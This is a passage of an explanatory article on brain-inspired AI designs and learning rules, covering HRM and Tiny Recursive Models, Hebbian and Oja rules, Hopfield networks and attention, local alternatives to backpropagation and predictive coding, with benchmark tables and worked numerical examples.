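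Wang and colleagues told the auditors that earlier versions did receive the example pairs. They said these versions worked well on larger datasets of the same kind, but that identifiers worked significantly better with as little data as ARC provides. ARC Prize did not check this.

Wang and colleagues cite the feedback loops of the cortex as a model for refining an answer over repeated rounds. But the brain may not deserve credit for this technique. ARC Prize notes that the Universal Transformer, an earlier engineering design, already had both a refinement loop and a version of learned halting.

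### Removing the biology

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, simplified the design further in October 2025. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one two-layer network instead of HRM's two four-layer networks. She dropped the biological account of the two states and called them the current answer, y, and working notes, z. The network updates the notes six times, then the answer once, and runs this cycle three times per round. Backpropagation runs through all seven updates of the last cycle.

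With 7 million weights, TRM scored 44.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 85.3 per cent on Maze-Hard, better than HRM on each. A variant without attention scored 87.4 per cent on Sudoku-Extreme but solved none of the mazes. The version with attention scored 74.7 per cent on Sudoku-Extreme, well above HRM's 55 per cent.

TRM and HRM differ in so many ways that their overall scores reveal little about the effect of each difference, but Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed one component at a time. The table shows the results on Sudoku-Extreme.

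| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 87.4 |
| Separate networks for the two states | 82.4 |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6 |
| One state instead of two | 71.9 |
| One-step gradient | 56.5 |

The one-step gradient did the most harm, lowering TRM's score by 31 points. Wang and colleagues had presented it as closer to how the cortex learns, and it does save memory. But it relies on the assumption that HRM's state has settled after only four updates, which may partly explain the drop. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, also found that HRM violates this assumption and tends to stay with the first stable answer it reaches, right or wrong.

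Like HRM, TRM depends on the ARC training procedure. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) attribute much of TRM's score to solving many altered copies of each test puzzle and taking a majority vote.

### What the slow and fast states do

Wang and colleagues had one more argument from biology, a comparison with the cortex of mice. It relies on the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a set of activity patterns makes use of. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along each direction, the ratio is

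(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Four equal variances give a participation ratio of 4, while a single nonzero variance gives 1. In mice, higher cortical areas have ratios about 2.25 times those of lower areas. In the trained HRM, the slow state had a ratio of 90 and the fast state 30, a factor of about 3. Before training, the two ratios were almost equal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. If the slow state simply holds the current answer, as Jolicoeur-Martineau proposes, it has to vary a great deal from one Sudoku to the next, which could also explain its higher ratio.

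Experiments that alter the states suggest that "planner" and "worker" are poor names for them. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that on Sudokus the slow state holds the developing solution, and freezing the fast state has almost no effect. In mazes, the fast state holds the developing route. Replacing it with the fast state from a different maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 per cent from the fourth round onwards, while swapping the slow state did little until the final round. They also trained a transformer with a single state that repeats 16 times, using the same Sudoku data and roughly the same size and settings. It solved slightly more puzzles than HRM.

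### Whether several timescales help

TRM was not justified by appeal to cortical hierarchy, but it still updated one state more often than the other. Removing that arrangement lowered its Sudoku score by 15 points, so the different timescales might have been useful even if the two modules weren't.

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, tested this directly. Their model has one state, and each of its 512 channels mixes new output into its old value at a fixed rate a:

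new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × output.

A channel with an update rate of a = 1 holds only the latest output. At the slowest rate, a = 1/49, a channel moves about 2 per cent of the way from its current value to the latest output at each step. The answer comes only from the slower half of the channels.

Glass and colleagues gave this model the same data, number of weights and computation as TRM, which they also retuned. At the end of training, the new model solved 91.2 per cent of the Sudokus and TRM solved 77.3 per cent, although TRM had reached 88.3 per cent before it began to overfit. The new model solved 55 per cent without averaging and 81.9 per cent when every channel shared one rate. Using a range of timescales therefore added about 9 percentage points, with nothing else changed.

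This is much better evidence for multiple timescales than anything in the HRM paper, though it comes from two training runs on one kind of puzzle. Glass and colleagues think the slow channels help by stopping the network from memorising its small training set. They present this as a classical idea in recurrent networks and cite engineering precedents, but do not appeal to the cortex.

On Maze-Hard the two models tied. Glass and colleagues found that TRM's code generated inconsistent training answers for mazes with more than one shortest path. After they fixed this, TRM reached 94.5 per cent, so the published gap between HRM and TRM on mazes is not a reliable measure of either design.

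Sapient has kept the hierarchy in HRM-Text, a language model with a billion weights that cost about $1,500 to train (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It approaches the scores of open models two to seven times its size, with 96 to 432 times less computation by the researchers' own estimate. But this is not a controlled comparison, because HRM-Text trained only on questions or instructions paired with answers, while most language models begin with huge amounts of raw text.

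The paper's internal comparisons are more informative because they hold training computation constant. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, an ordinary transformer scored 40.6 per cent. Training it to predict only the answers raised the score to 47.7, and letting it read each question in both directions raised it to 53.2. Replacing the transformer with HRM raised it to 60.7. The architecture therefore helped, but less than the changes in training and attention combined. HRM also adds repetition as well as hierarchy, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from hierarchy alone.

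A transformer that repeats its layers without a fast and a slow module is the better baseline for isolating the hierarchy's effect. On DROP, a reading test, one such model scored 76.2 per cent, another repeating design called RINS scored 79.9, and HRM scored 82.2. The hierarchy may therefore add 2 to 6 points on DROP, according to the company that designed it. That is a larger gain than the puzzle experiments suggest, and it needs independent replication.

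HRM-Text drops learned halting for simplicity and sends errors back through up to five updates instead of two. In 2025 the team defended the short path as a good fit with the cortex. In 2026 they described a gradual move from short paths to longer ones as consistent with biological learning. Biology offers little guidance on path length if it can support both choices.

### ARC scores beside those of frontier models

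HRM became known for beating language models, so the table compares its scores with those of current language models. Scores for the small models are from public evaluation tasks unless noted.

| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer, one pass | 27 million | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| HRM, hidden tasks | 27 million | 32 | 2 |
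| TRM | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Glass and colleagues' model | about 7 million | 50.0 | 8.3 |
| Grok 4 with custom software, 2025 | 1.7 trillion | 79.6 | 29.4 |
| Frontier language models, 2026 | mostly undisclosed | – | 70–80 |

The last row comes from the online book *ARC-AGI and Small Models*, and the newest models may well do better. Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison with "most LLMs" was fair in 2025, although her own table showed Grok 4 far ahead. Glass and colleagues' model leads TRM by half a percentage point on ARC-AGI-2, which is less than one of the 120 test puzzles.

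These comparisons between small and large models are not like for like, because the small ones train from scratch on the puzzles' own examples, while frontier models have learned from enormous amounts of other data. The small networks do show how much a model with 7 million weights can do, but brain-like hierarchy isn't the only way to get such results. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a plain looped transformer. Glass and colleagues report that it scored 53.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 16 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with a single attempt per puzzle, though it had more layers and trained for longer than their own model. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger scored 13.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with a program that contains no neural network.

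Frontier laboratories have moved on to ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well an agent learns over a long task. Scores on this test can also depend as much on the software around a model as on the model itself. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored poorly partly because the test software discarded its earlier reasoning and cut off old messages.

### Neural timing and cortical columns

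The Continuous Thought Machine, introduced by the Tokyo company Sakana AI in 2025, draws on a different property of the brain, the timing of neural activity. Each of its neurons has its own small network that processes a short history of the neuron's inputs, whereas in most artificial networks a neuron's output depends only on its current input. The machine runs for a series of internal steps, even on a still image, and computes its answer from which neurons were active together over those steps. It measures this for a pair of neurons by multiplying their activities at each step and adding the products. For example, two neurons that both follow the pattern 1, 0, 1 score 2, while a neuron with the pattern 0, 1, 0 scores 0 with either of them.

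Sakana's researchers reported that the machine outperformed LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, at tracing routes through mazes and at tracking whether a long sequence contains an odd or even number of negative values. The networks were matched for number of weights, which made this a fairer comparison than the one between HRM and language models. But LSTMs differ from the machine in almost every other way, so the result doesn't show that timing was responsible. On ImageNet the machine classified about 72 per cent of images correctly, well short of the best vision models, although its designers were not aiming for a record.

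Monty, a system from the Thousand Brains Project, departs much further from standard deep learning. It is based on Jeff Hawkins and colleagues' theory of cortical columns, the small, similar-looking units that repeat across the cortex. In this theory, each column learns complete models of objects by combining what it senses with where it is sensing. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) uses the term "reference frames" for the coordinate systems that define these locations.

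In Monty, a learning module plays the role of a column. As a sensor moves over a mug, for example, the module records a curved edge at one location and a handle at another, and these features and locations become its model of the mug. To recognise an object later, the module compares each new observation with its stored models and discards the objects and orientations that don't fit. Several modules with their own sensors can vote, so they need fewer movements.

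*Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) tested Monty on recognising simulated household objects and identifying their orientation. Monty learned from few views and retained earlier objects as it learned new ones, whereas a vision transformer trained on the objects in sequence forgot them. The transformer is a reasonable representative of current practice but not a matched baseline. Monty stores a separate model for each object, so learning about a spoon doesn't change its model of a mug. A simple database of object shapes would also retain earlier objects, without any cortical columns. To find out whether the cortical design helps, researchers would have to compare Monty with an ordinary system that receives the same measurements of shape and position and also stores each object separately.

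## Hebbian learning and other local learning rules

Most of the systems described so far borrow the arrangement or timing of neurons from the brain but learn by backpropagation. Hebbian learning borrows a rule from neuroscience for changing the connections between neurons. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Neuroscientists have since found abundant evidence of changes like this in real synapses.

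### Hebb's rule and Oja's correction

Take an artificial neuron without a bias or nonlinearity, so that its output y is just the weighted sum of its inputs. Hebb's rule is

Δwᵢ = η xᵢ y,

where xᵢ is an input, Δwᵢ is the change in its weight wᵢ, and η is a small step size. A synapse has access to both xᵢ and y, so the rule is local. It is also unstable. A larger weight produces a larger output, which makes the next increase larger still, and nothing in the formula brings the weight back down.

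Suppose there are two inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Averaged over many examples, the rule gives

Δw₁ = η(w₁ + 0.8w₂) and Δw₂ = η(0.8w₁ + w₂).

Each step therefore multiplies the sum of the weights by 1 + 1.8η and their difference by 1 + 0.2η. With η = 0.1 and starting weights of 1 and 0, both weights exceed 1,900 after 50 steps and differ by less than 3. The weight vector now points in a sensible direction, with nearly equal weights, but the weights keep growing.

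In 1982 the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja added a term that shrinks them:

Δwᵢ = η y (xᵢ − y wᵢ).

For small steps, this has the same effect as applying Hebb's rule and then rescaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1. The rule is still local, because the new term uses only the output and the weight itself.

In the example, the average change in the first weight is now η(w₁ + 0.8w₂ − v w₁), where v is the variance of the output, and the second weight changes in the same way. Starting from (1, 0), the first step gives (1, 0.08). The weights stop changing at (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71), because v = 1.8 and w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1.8w₁ there, so the two terms cancel. The terms also cancel at (1, −1)/√2, but any small change in direction away from that point grows.

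The direction (1, 1)/√2 is the first principal component, the direction along which the inputs vary most. It captures 1.8 of their total variance of 2, or 90 per cent. Statisticians had worked with principal components since 1901 and could already compute them, and Oja's rule showed how a neuron could find the first one. The rule is limited in deep networks because neurons that share the same inputs all find the same component unless something makes them differ, and because the direction in which inputs vary most may be useless for the task.

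### Hopfield networks and attention

Also in 1982, the physicist John Hopfield used Hebbian learning to build a memory. In a Hopfield network, every neuron connects to every other, and each has a state s of +1 or −1. To store a set of patterns, the network sets the weight between neurons i and j to

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢ ξⱼ,

where N is the number of neurons, ξᵢ is the value of neuron i in a pattern, and the sum runs over the patterns. Neurons that agree in most patterns get a positive connection, and those that usually disagree get a negative one.

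Recall starts from a damaged pattern. The neurons update one at a time, each taking the sign of its total weighted input. Suppose a network of four neurons has stored (1, 1, −1, −1) and starts from (−1, 1, −1, −1). The first neuron receives ¼ from each of the other three, a total of ¾, so it flips to +1, which restores the stored pattern.

Hopfield proved that this process always settles by defining an energy,

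E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

with the sum over all pairs of different neurons. No update can raise it. In the example, it falls from 0 to −1.5. Stored patterns sit at the bottom of valleys, and recall rolls downhill. The proof requires the connection from i to j to equal the one from j to i. Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2025), in *Weight transport through spike timing for robust local gradients*, trace this symmetry to spin glasses, the disordered magnets on which such networks are modelled. Hopfield's network therefore owes a good deal to physics as well as to neuroscience.

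The memory can hold only about 0.138 random patterns per neuron, or 138 in a network of 1,000 neurons, even if one or two per cent of the neurons in a recalled pattern are allowed to be wrong. Beyond that, the patterns interfere so much that recall collapses.

In 2016 Hopfield and Dmitry Krotov raised the capacity by making the valleys steeper. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues then introduced a version with continuous values in 2020. Its update is

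new s = Σ pₘ xₘ, with pₘ proportional to exp(β xₘ·s),

where the xₘ are the stored patterns, the shares pₘ add up to 1, and β controls how sharply the network prefers the best match. If two patterns have similarities of 2 and 0 to the current state, then β = 1 gives them shares of 88 and 12 per cent. With β = 3, the first gets 99.8 per cent.

This update has the same form as transformer attention. An attention layer compares a query with a set of keys, turns the similarities into weights that sum to one in the same way, and uses them to average a set of values. The two formulas are the same if the query is the state, the stored patterns are both the keys and the values, and β is one over the square root of the number of dimensions. In a transformer, however, the keys and values are separate learned transformations of the text, and each layer makes only one update.

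Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention resembles a modern Hopfield network, but attention came out of research on machine translation in 2014, six years before their result. The modern network also no longer uses Hebbian storage. A classical Hopfield network adds all its memories into one shared set of synapses, whereas the modern version keeps every pattern separately, as attention does.

### Fast weights and linear attention

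Fast weights have a stronger claim to be Hebbian. Most networks keep their weights fixed after training, but fast weights change while the network is processing an input and act as its short-term memory. Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut used them in 1987, and in the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one network to write the fast weights of another. In the simplest version, the network stores a value v under a key k by updating a table of weights W:

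W ← W + v kᵀ.

Each entry of the memory matrix W changes by the product of two activities, as in Hebb's rule. To read the memory, the network multiplies W by a query. If it has stored (3, 5) under the key (1, 0), the query (1, 0) returns (3, 5). If it then stores (1, 0) under the key (0.6, 0.8), the same query returns (3.6, 5), because the keys overlap and the memories interfere.

The result of a query is the sum of all stored values, each multiplied by k·q. This is called linear attention, which is attention without the step that turns similarities into shares. Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed it for transformers in 2020 to save computation, since W stays the same size however long the text is. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber pointed out in 2021 that it is equivalent to fast weights.

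This resemblance, too, was noticed afterwards, but it then influenced new designs. Schlag and colleagues used it to design a memory that replaces the old value stored under a key instead of adding to it. Some recent language models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, use a design derived from that one. The replacement step is the delta rule, which engineers devised in 1960.

### The Dragon Hatchling

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) gives this kind of memory an explicitly biological form. Its language model, developed at the company Pathway, has a synapse for each pair of neurons. When activity in one neuron leads to activity in a neuron in the next layer, the synapse between them strengthens by the product of the two activities. These synapses hold only the working memory, while backpropagation sets the permanent weights, as in a transformer.

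The model has two versions. In the more brain-like one, neurons signal along individual connections. In the version that Kosowski and colleagues trained, neurons broadcast to all the others through a narrow shared channel, usually of 256 numbers, and store the memory in compressed form. The two are mathematically equivalent under certain settings, apart from some normalisation steps. But the trained model doesn't store individual synapses, so the researchers had to reconstruct their values for analysis.

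With the same training data and between 10 million and 1 billion weights, the Dragon Hatchling performed about as well on language and translation as transformers built like GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. In the translation test, a variant with extra gating matched the transformer at every size. However, the comparison did not control for computation. The Dragon Hatchling reuses the same weights in every layer, so it performs more computation per weight for each token than a standard transformer does. The two models also differ in much more than their memory. The result shows that a language model with Hebbian working memory can perform about as well as an older transformer design at modest scale. Testing whether the Hebbian interpretation adds anything would require a comparison with an ordinary linear-attention model.

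Kosowski and colleagues tested how much the model depends on backpropagation by stopping error signals from travelling back to earlier points in the text. The model could still produce some language but could no longer match concepts between languages. Its loss on English text, where lower is better, rose to between 0.75 and 1.05, compared with about 0.65 for a model that predicts English without seeing the sentence to be translated.

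The interpretability claims rest partly on sparse activity, with only about 5 per cent of the neurons active at a time. In a model trained on European Parliament transcripts, the researchers found one synapse that strengthened when a currency was mentioned and another that responded to countries. The currency synapse reacted to both "British Pound" and "livre sterling". The researchers tested this synapse on 50 new sentences about currencies and 50 about European politics. When each currency sentence was paired with each politics sentence, the currency sentence produced the higher synapse value in about 95 per cent of pairs.

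That is good evidence that this synapse tracks currencies, but weaker evidence that the model as a whole is easy to interpret. The researchers found the synapses by searching for ones that separated sentences with and without a concept, and a model with 32,768 neurons has about a billion pairs of neurons to search. The test also can't show whether the model uses the synapse when it translates, which would require altering the synapse and seeing whether the translation changes.

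Kosowski and colleagues joined a French and a Portuguese translation model by placing their neurons side by side, without further training. The combined model translated both languages into English almost as well as before, but mixed up Spanish, French and Portuguese when translating from English.

### Training deep networks with local rules

Setting the permanent weights of a deep network with a local rule is harder, because Hebb's rule doesn't use information about errors. One approach is feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in 2016. It sends errors back through fixed random weights, so the backward weights don't have to match the forward ones.

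In the earlier example of a chain with weights of 2 and 3, the correction to the first weight was proportional to the second weight, 3. Feedback alignment replaces that 3 with a random number. A value of 0.5 would make the correction too small but keep its direction, while −0.5 would reverse the direction, at least at first. The random number then affects how the first weight changes, which alters the activity reaching the second weight and so how the second weight learns. In wide networks, this tends to bring the forward weights into rough agreement with the random backward ones, but it isn't guaranteed to. In a chain of two neurons, Gierlich and colleagues found that the backward weight started with the wrong sign in about half the runs, which could drive the forward weights away from their targets.

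Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and target propagation at scale in 2018. Target propagation sends back desired activities instead of errors, through connections trained to undo the forward computation. The team chose network designs that suited target propagation and tuned each method separately. On ImageNet, networks trained with backpropagation classified 28.6 per cent of images correctly, compared with 6.9 per cent for feedback alignment and 1.7 per cent for the best form of target propagation. Guessing would give 0.1 per cent. The team cautioned that engineers had spent years refining networks for backpropagation, so it was too early to rule out target propagation.

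Later work suggested that the random backward weights were much of the problem. In *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018), networks whose backward weights shared only the signs of the forward ones performed nearly as well on ImageNet as networks trained with backpropagation. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) describes similar success with methods that align the two sets of weights during training. Backward weights can therefore work without matching the forward ones exactly, but a brain would still need a way to get the signs right.

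**SoftHebb** dispenses with error signals altogether. *SoftHebb* (Moraitis, 2021) introduced it for networks with a single layer, and Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, extended it to deeper ones. The neurons in a layer compete, so that each neuron k turns its total input uₖ into a share yₖ of the layer's activity. The weights change by

Δwᵢₖ = η yₖ (xᵢ − uₖ wᵢₖ).

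This would be Oja's rule if uₖ replaced yₖ. Competition makes the neurons learn different features. Journé and colleagues also reversed the sign of the weight change for every neuron except the most active one. They trained each layer in turn, with a single pass through the images and no labels, then used labels to train a simple classifier on top.

SoftHebb reached 80.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.0 per cent for the same network trained by backpropagation. Journé and colleagues also tested networks whose weights stayed random. With one convolutional layer, random weights gave 63.9 per cent, an older Hebbian rule 62.7, SoftHebb 71.1 and backpropagation 72.4. The older rule was therefore no better than random weights, while SoftHebb came close to backpropagation.

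On ImageNet, SoftHebb scored 27.3 per cent, compared with 14.0 per cent for random weights. Journé and colleagues lacked the computing resources to train the same network by backpropagation. On a ten-category subset, SoftHebb scored 81.0 per cent and backpropagation 85.3 per cent. SoftHebb scored higher than backpropagation on STL-10, at 76.2 per cent against 74.5 per cent, but that dataset has few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, which the backpropagation baseline couldn't use. SimCLR, which applies backpropagation to unlabelled images, scored 86.3 per cent on STL-10 with a different network.

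**The forward-forward algorithm**, which Hinton proposed in 2022, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. As *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains, each layer has its own objective, called goodness, such as the sum of its squared activities. Each layer adjusts its weights to raise its goodness in the first pass, when the network receives an image combined with its correct label, and to lower it in the second, when the label is wrong. To classify a new image, the network can try every label and choose the one with the highest total goodness. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) notes that this in effect trains a series of networks with one hidden layer each, so the early layers don't learn what would help the later ones.

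Hinton reported that his forward-forward algorithm reached about 59 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 63 per cent for backpropagation in a similar network. He reported no results on ImageNet. A later convolutional version by Papachristodoulou and colleagues reached about 78 per cent on CIFAR-10. It makes groups of neurons compete and does not need training images paired with wrong labels.

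### Aligning distant synapses

Gierlich and colleagues, a group led from the University of Bern, developed a way for synapses to match in strength without communicating. Their method, spike-based alignment learning, relies on the random timing of nerve impulses, or spikes. Suppose neurons A and B connect in both directions, but the connection from A to B is stronger. B will then tend to fire sooner after A than A does after B. Each synapse weakens when its sending neuron fires just before its receiving neuron, and strengthens when the order is reversed. On average, the stronger connection weakens and the weaker one strengthens until they match. If only the backward synapse follows this rule, its strength comes to match that of the forward one.

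On CIFAR-10, this method scored 79.6 per cent, compared with 69.5 for feedback alignment and 83.8 for backpropagation, closing about 70 per cent of the gap between those two. *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment* (Guerguiev, Kording and Richards, 2019) had introduced a method that scored 78.7 in the same test, so the new method improved only slightly on earlier spike-based work. However, it needs less machinery at each synapse and tolerates differences between neurons.

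The experiment tested only alignment rather than a complete local learning system. Ordinary gradient descent trained the forward weights, and a separate spiking network aligned the backward weights in only the last three of five layers. Mihai Petrovici, who leads the Bern group, said in the University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) that the goal was "not to replace backpropagation on conventional computers".

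The table compares accuracy in per cent. "Backprop" means backpropagation in the same or a similar network. The networks differ between rows, so comparisons are fairest within a row.

| Method and source | CIFAR-10 | Backprop | ImageNet | Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment, Bartunov and colleagues | – | – | 6.9 | 28.6 |
| Target propagation, Bartunov and colleagues | – | – | 1.7 | 28.6 |
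| Feedback alignment, Gierlich and colleagues | 69.5 | 83.8 | – | – |
| Spike-based alignment, Gierlich and colleagues | 79.6 | 83.8 | – | – |
| SoftHebb, Journé and colleagues | 80.3 | 84.0 | 27.3 | – |
| Forward-forward, Hinton | 59 | 63 | – | – |

Some of SoftHebb's large advantage over feedback alignment on ImageNet comes from its architecture, including the weight sharing that Bartunov and colleagues deliberately left out. Even with random weights, SoftHebb's network scored 14.0 per cent, twice as much as Bartunov and colleagues' network scored after training. All these scores are far below those of larger networks trained with backpropagation, which score over 99 per cent on CIFAR-10.

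### Cortical circuits and other recent results

*‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) models how the cortex might calculate the errors that guide learning. Each area in the model has representation neurons, which carry the signal forward, and error neurons, which pass errors backward. An error neuron multiplies the error it receives by how sensitive the local representation neurons currently are, as backpropagation does at each layer. It sends the result to nearby representation neurons, whose synapses then change by a local rule. Computing and learning both run continuously, without separate phases. The model is closely related to predictive coding.

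To test whether errors could cross several areas, Max and colleagues trained the model to imitate randomly generated networks of up to five layers. It did as well as backpropagation, while two other cortical models, which calculate errors within the branches of single neurons, performed poorly when errors had to cross more than two areas. On the hardest version, even backpropagation made little use of the early layers, so that test provides little evidence about learning in deep networks. The other tasks were small, such as balancing a pole on a cart and generating ten images of digits. The model also did not learn its backward weights. To save computation, the researchers set them to noisy copies of the forward weights instead of using a rule to align the two.

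Other members of the Bern group have worked on errors that extend over time. In their theory, described in the Bernstein Network's *From brains to AI* (2026), neurons predict their own near-future output. This lets a network approximate backpropagation through a sequence as it unfolds, without storing and replaying it.

Two methods presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2026 came closer to matching backpropagation on ordinary benchmarks. *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees* (Caillon and colleagues, 2026) describes sending errors directly from the output to each layer, so that layers can update in parallel for most of training. It reports that the method can train modern architectures and closes much of the gap to backpropagation. *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a forward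 network that recognises images with a backward one that reconstructs them. It reports performance comparable to backpropagation on image recognition, image generation and predicting values from sequences. The potential advantages of local rules are parallel updates and a better fit with brains or special hardware, but neither result shows that they learn better than backpropagation.

### Spiking networks

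Spiking networks, like the one that aligns weights in the Bern experiment, use brief all-or-nothing pulses instead of the continuous outputs of ordinary artificial neurons. A neuron adds up its input over time and fires when the total crosses a threshold, so the timing of its spikes can carry information. The threshold makes training difficult because a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't affect whether a neuron fires, which leaves backpropagation without a useful gradient. Engineers usually get round this with surrogate gradients, keeping the sharp threshold when the network runs forward but treating it as a smooth curve when they calculate the errors. The best spiking networks therefore usually rely on backpropagation for their accuracy, even though their signals look more like the brain's. They can still save energy, because a suitable chip does little work when no spike arrives, but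 the saving depends on the hardware and on how rarely the neurons fire. This saving comes from running the network, and a chip that uses a tenth of the electricity may still need just as many examples to learn the same task.

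## Predictive coding as an alternative to backpropagation

In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and the network adjusts itself to reduce the errors. In *SpatialPC*, Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026) describe predictive coding as the most developed of the main families of local learning rules. Some researchers value it as a way for the brain to approximate backpropagation. Others think it can learn better than backpropagation, from fewer examples and with less damage to what the network has already learned. The evidence so far suggests that it is hard for predictive coding to both approximate backpropagation and improve on it.

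### From signal compression to the visual cortex

Predictive coding began in engineering, when the information theorist Peter Elias proposed in 1955 that a sender and a receiver run the same predictor on the signal so far, so that the sender has to transmit only the prediction errors. For example, suppose a signal runs 100, 102, 104, 107, and the predictor assumes that each step will repeat the last one. After the first two values it predicts 104 and then 106, so the sender transmits 0 and 1 instead of 104 and 107, which takes fewer bits. *Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) describes how engineers used such schemes to save bandwidth in video transmission, and traces the neuroscience version partly to information theory and to Horace Barlow's principle that the senses remove redundancy.

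In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard used the same idea to model the visual cortex. In their model, higher areas send predictions down, and lower areas send back only the prediction errors. After training on natural images, some of the model's error neurons responded strongly to a short bar but weakly to a longer one, as some neurons in V1 do. Long edges are common in natural scenes, so the higher area predicts them well and little error remains. The model explained this puzzling behaviour of V1 neurons, but it wasn't yet a way to train image classifiers.

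James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz turned predictive coding into an alternative to backpropagation in 2017. Seely and Gould (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* that this meant reversing the direction of the predictions, so that they run from input to output as in an ordinary neural network. The version that competes with backpropagation is therefore quite different from the cortical model that inspired it.

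### The energy and the two phases

Let xₗ be the activities in layer l, Wₗ the weights leading into that layer, and f the nonlinearity. The network's energy is half the sum of all its squared prediction errors:

E = ½ Σₗ ‖xₗ − f(Wₗ xₗ₋₁)‖².

Training on one example goes like this:

1. Fix the first layer at the input and the last layer at the target. Usually an ordinary forward pass supplies the starting activities in between.
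2. Let the activities settle while the weights stay fixed. Each hidden neuron moves towards the value that the layer before it predicts, but also towards a value that would let it predict the next layer better.
3. Change each weight in proportion to the error of the receiving neuron times the activity of the sending one.
4. Release the activities and move on to the next example.

Both phases reduce the same energy, and each change needs information only from adjacent layers. If separate neurons carry the errors, step 3 is a Hebbian rule. Step 2 is harder to justify biologically, because errors travel back through the same weights that carried the predictions forward. Seely and Gould acknowledge that the weight transport problem therefore remains.

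Take a chain with no nonlinearity, an input of 1, weights of 1 and 2, and a target of 4. A forward pass gives a hidden activity of 1 and an output of 2, so the ordinary loss is ½ × 2² = 2. Once the output is fixed at 4, the energy depends on the hidden activity h:

E = ½(h − 1)² + ½(4 − 2h)².

With a step size of 0.1, h moves from 1 to 1.4, 1.6 and 1.7, and eventually settles at 1.8. The hidden error is then 0.8 and the output error is 4 − 3.6 = 0.4, so the energy is ½(0.64 + 0.16) = 0.4. Before scaling by the learning rate, the weight updates are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the first weight and 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72 for the second, compared with 4 and 2 under backpropagation.

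A larger learning rate could make up for the smaller steps, but not for their different proportions. The settled energy of 0.4 is the ordinary loss of 2 divided by 5, and 5 is one plus the square of the second weight. In a linear chain like this one, predictive coding therefore minimises the loss divided by a number that depends on the weights. It can lower this energy by reducing the loss or by increasing the divisor, so the second weight gets a larger share of the change than under backpropagation.

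### When it becomes backpropagation

For several years researchers treated this difference as a flaw and looked for ways to remove it. One way is to make the output error count for less in the energy. If it counts for a hundredth as much, h settles at about 1.04. The weight changes, multiplied by 100 to compensate, are then 3.85 and 2.00, and reducing the error's contribution further brings them arbitrarily close to 4 and 2.

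Another way is to freeze the predictions at their forward-pass values while the errors settle. In the example, the output error then stays at 2, the hidden error settles at 2 × 2 = 4, and the weight changes are exactly 4 and 2. In 2020 Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley used this approach to approximate backpropagation in convolutional and recurrent networks, but this took roughly 100 times as much computation as backpropagation. The same year, a group led by Yuhang Song obtained backpropagation's exact changes by updating the weights during the first settling steps instead of at the end.

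These results matter to neuroscience because they show that local signals can produce the same weight changes as backpropagation. They have little appeal for engineers who train networks on graphics chips, because predictive coding computes those changes more slowly.

### Prospective configuration

In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024), Song, Millidge and colleagues argued that the difference between predictive coding and backpropagation was worth keeping. When the neural activities settle fully, they move to roughly the values they should have after learning, and the weights then change to make those values permanent. Song and colleagues call this prospective configuration.

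Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound and keep expecting the smell. Suppose one hidden neuron connects the sight to both expectations, all weights are 1, and the target is 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. Backpropagation weakens the connection from the sight to the hidden neuron, which the prediction of the smell also relies on. With a learning rate of 0.2, one update lowers the prediction for the sound from 1 to 0.64, but also the prediction for the smell from 1 to 0.8.

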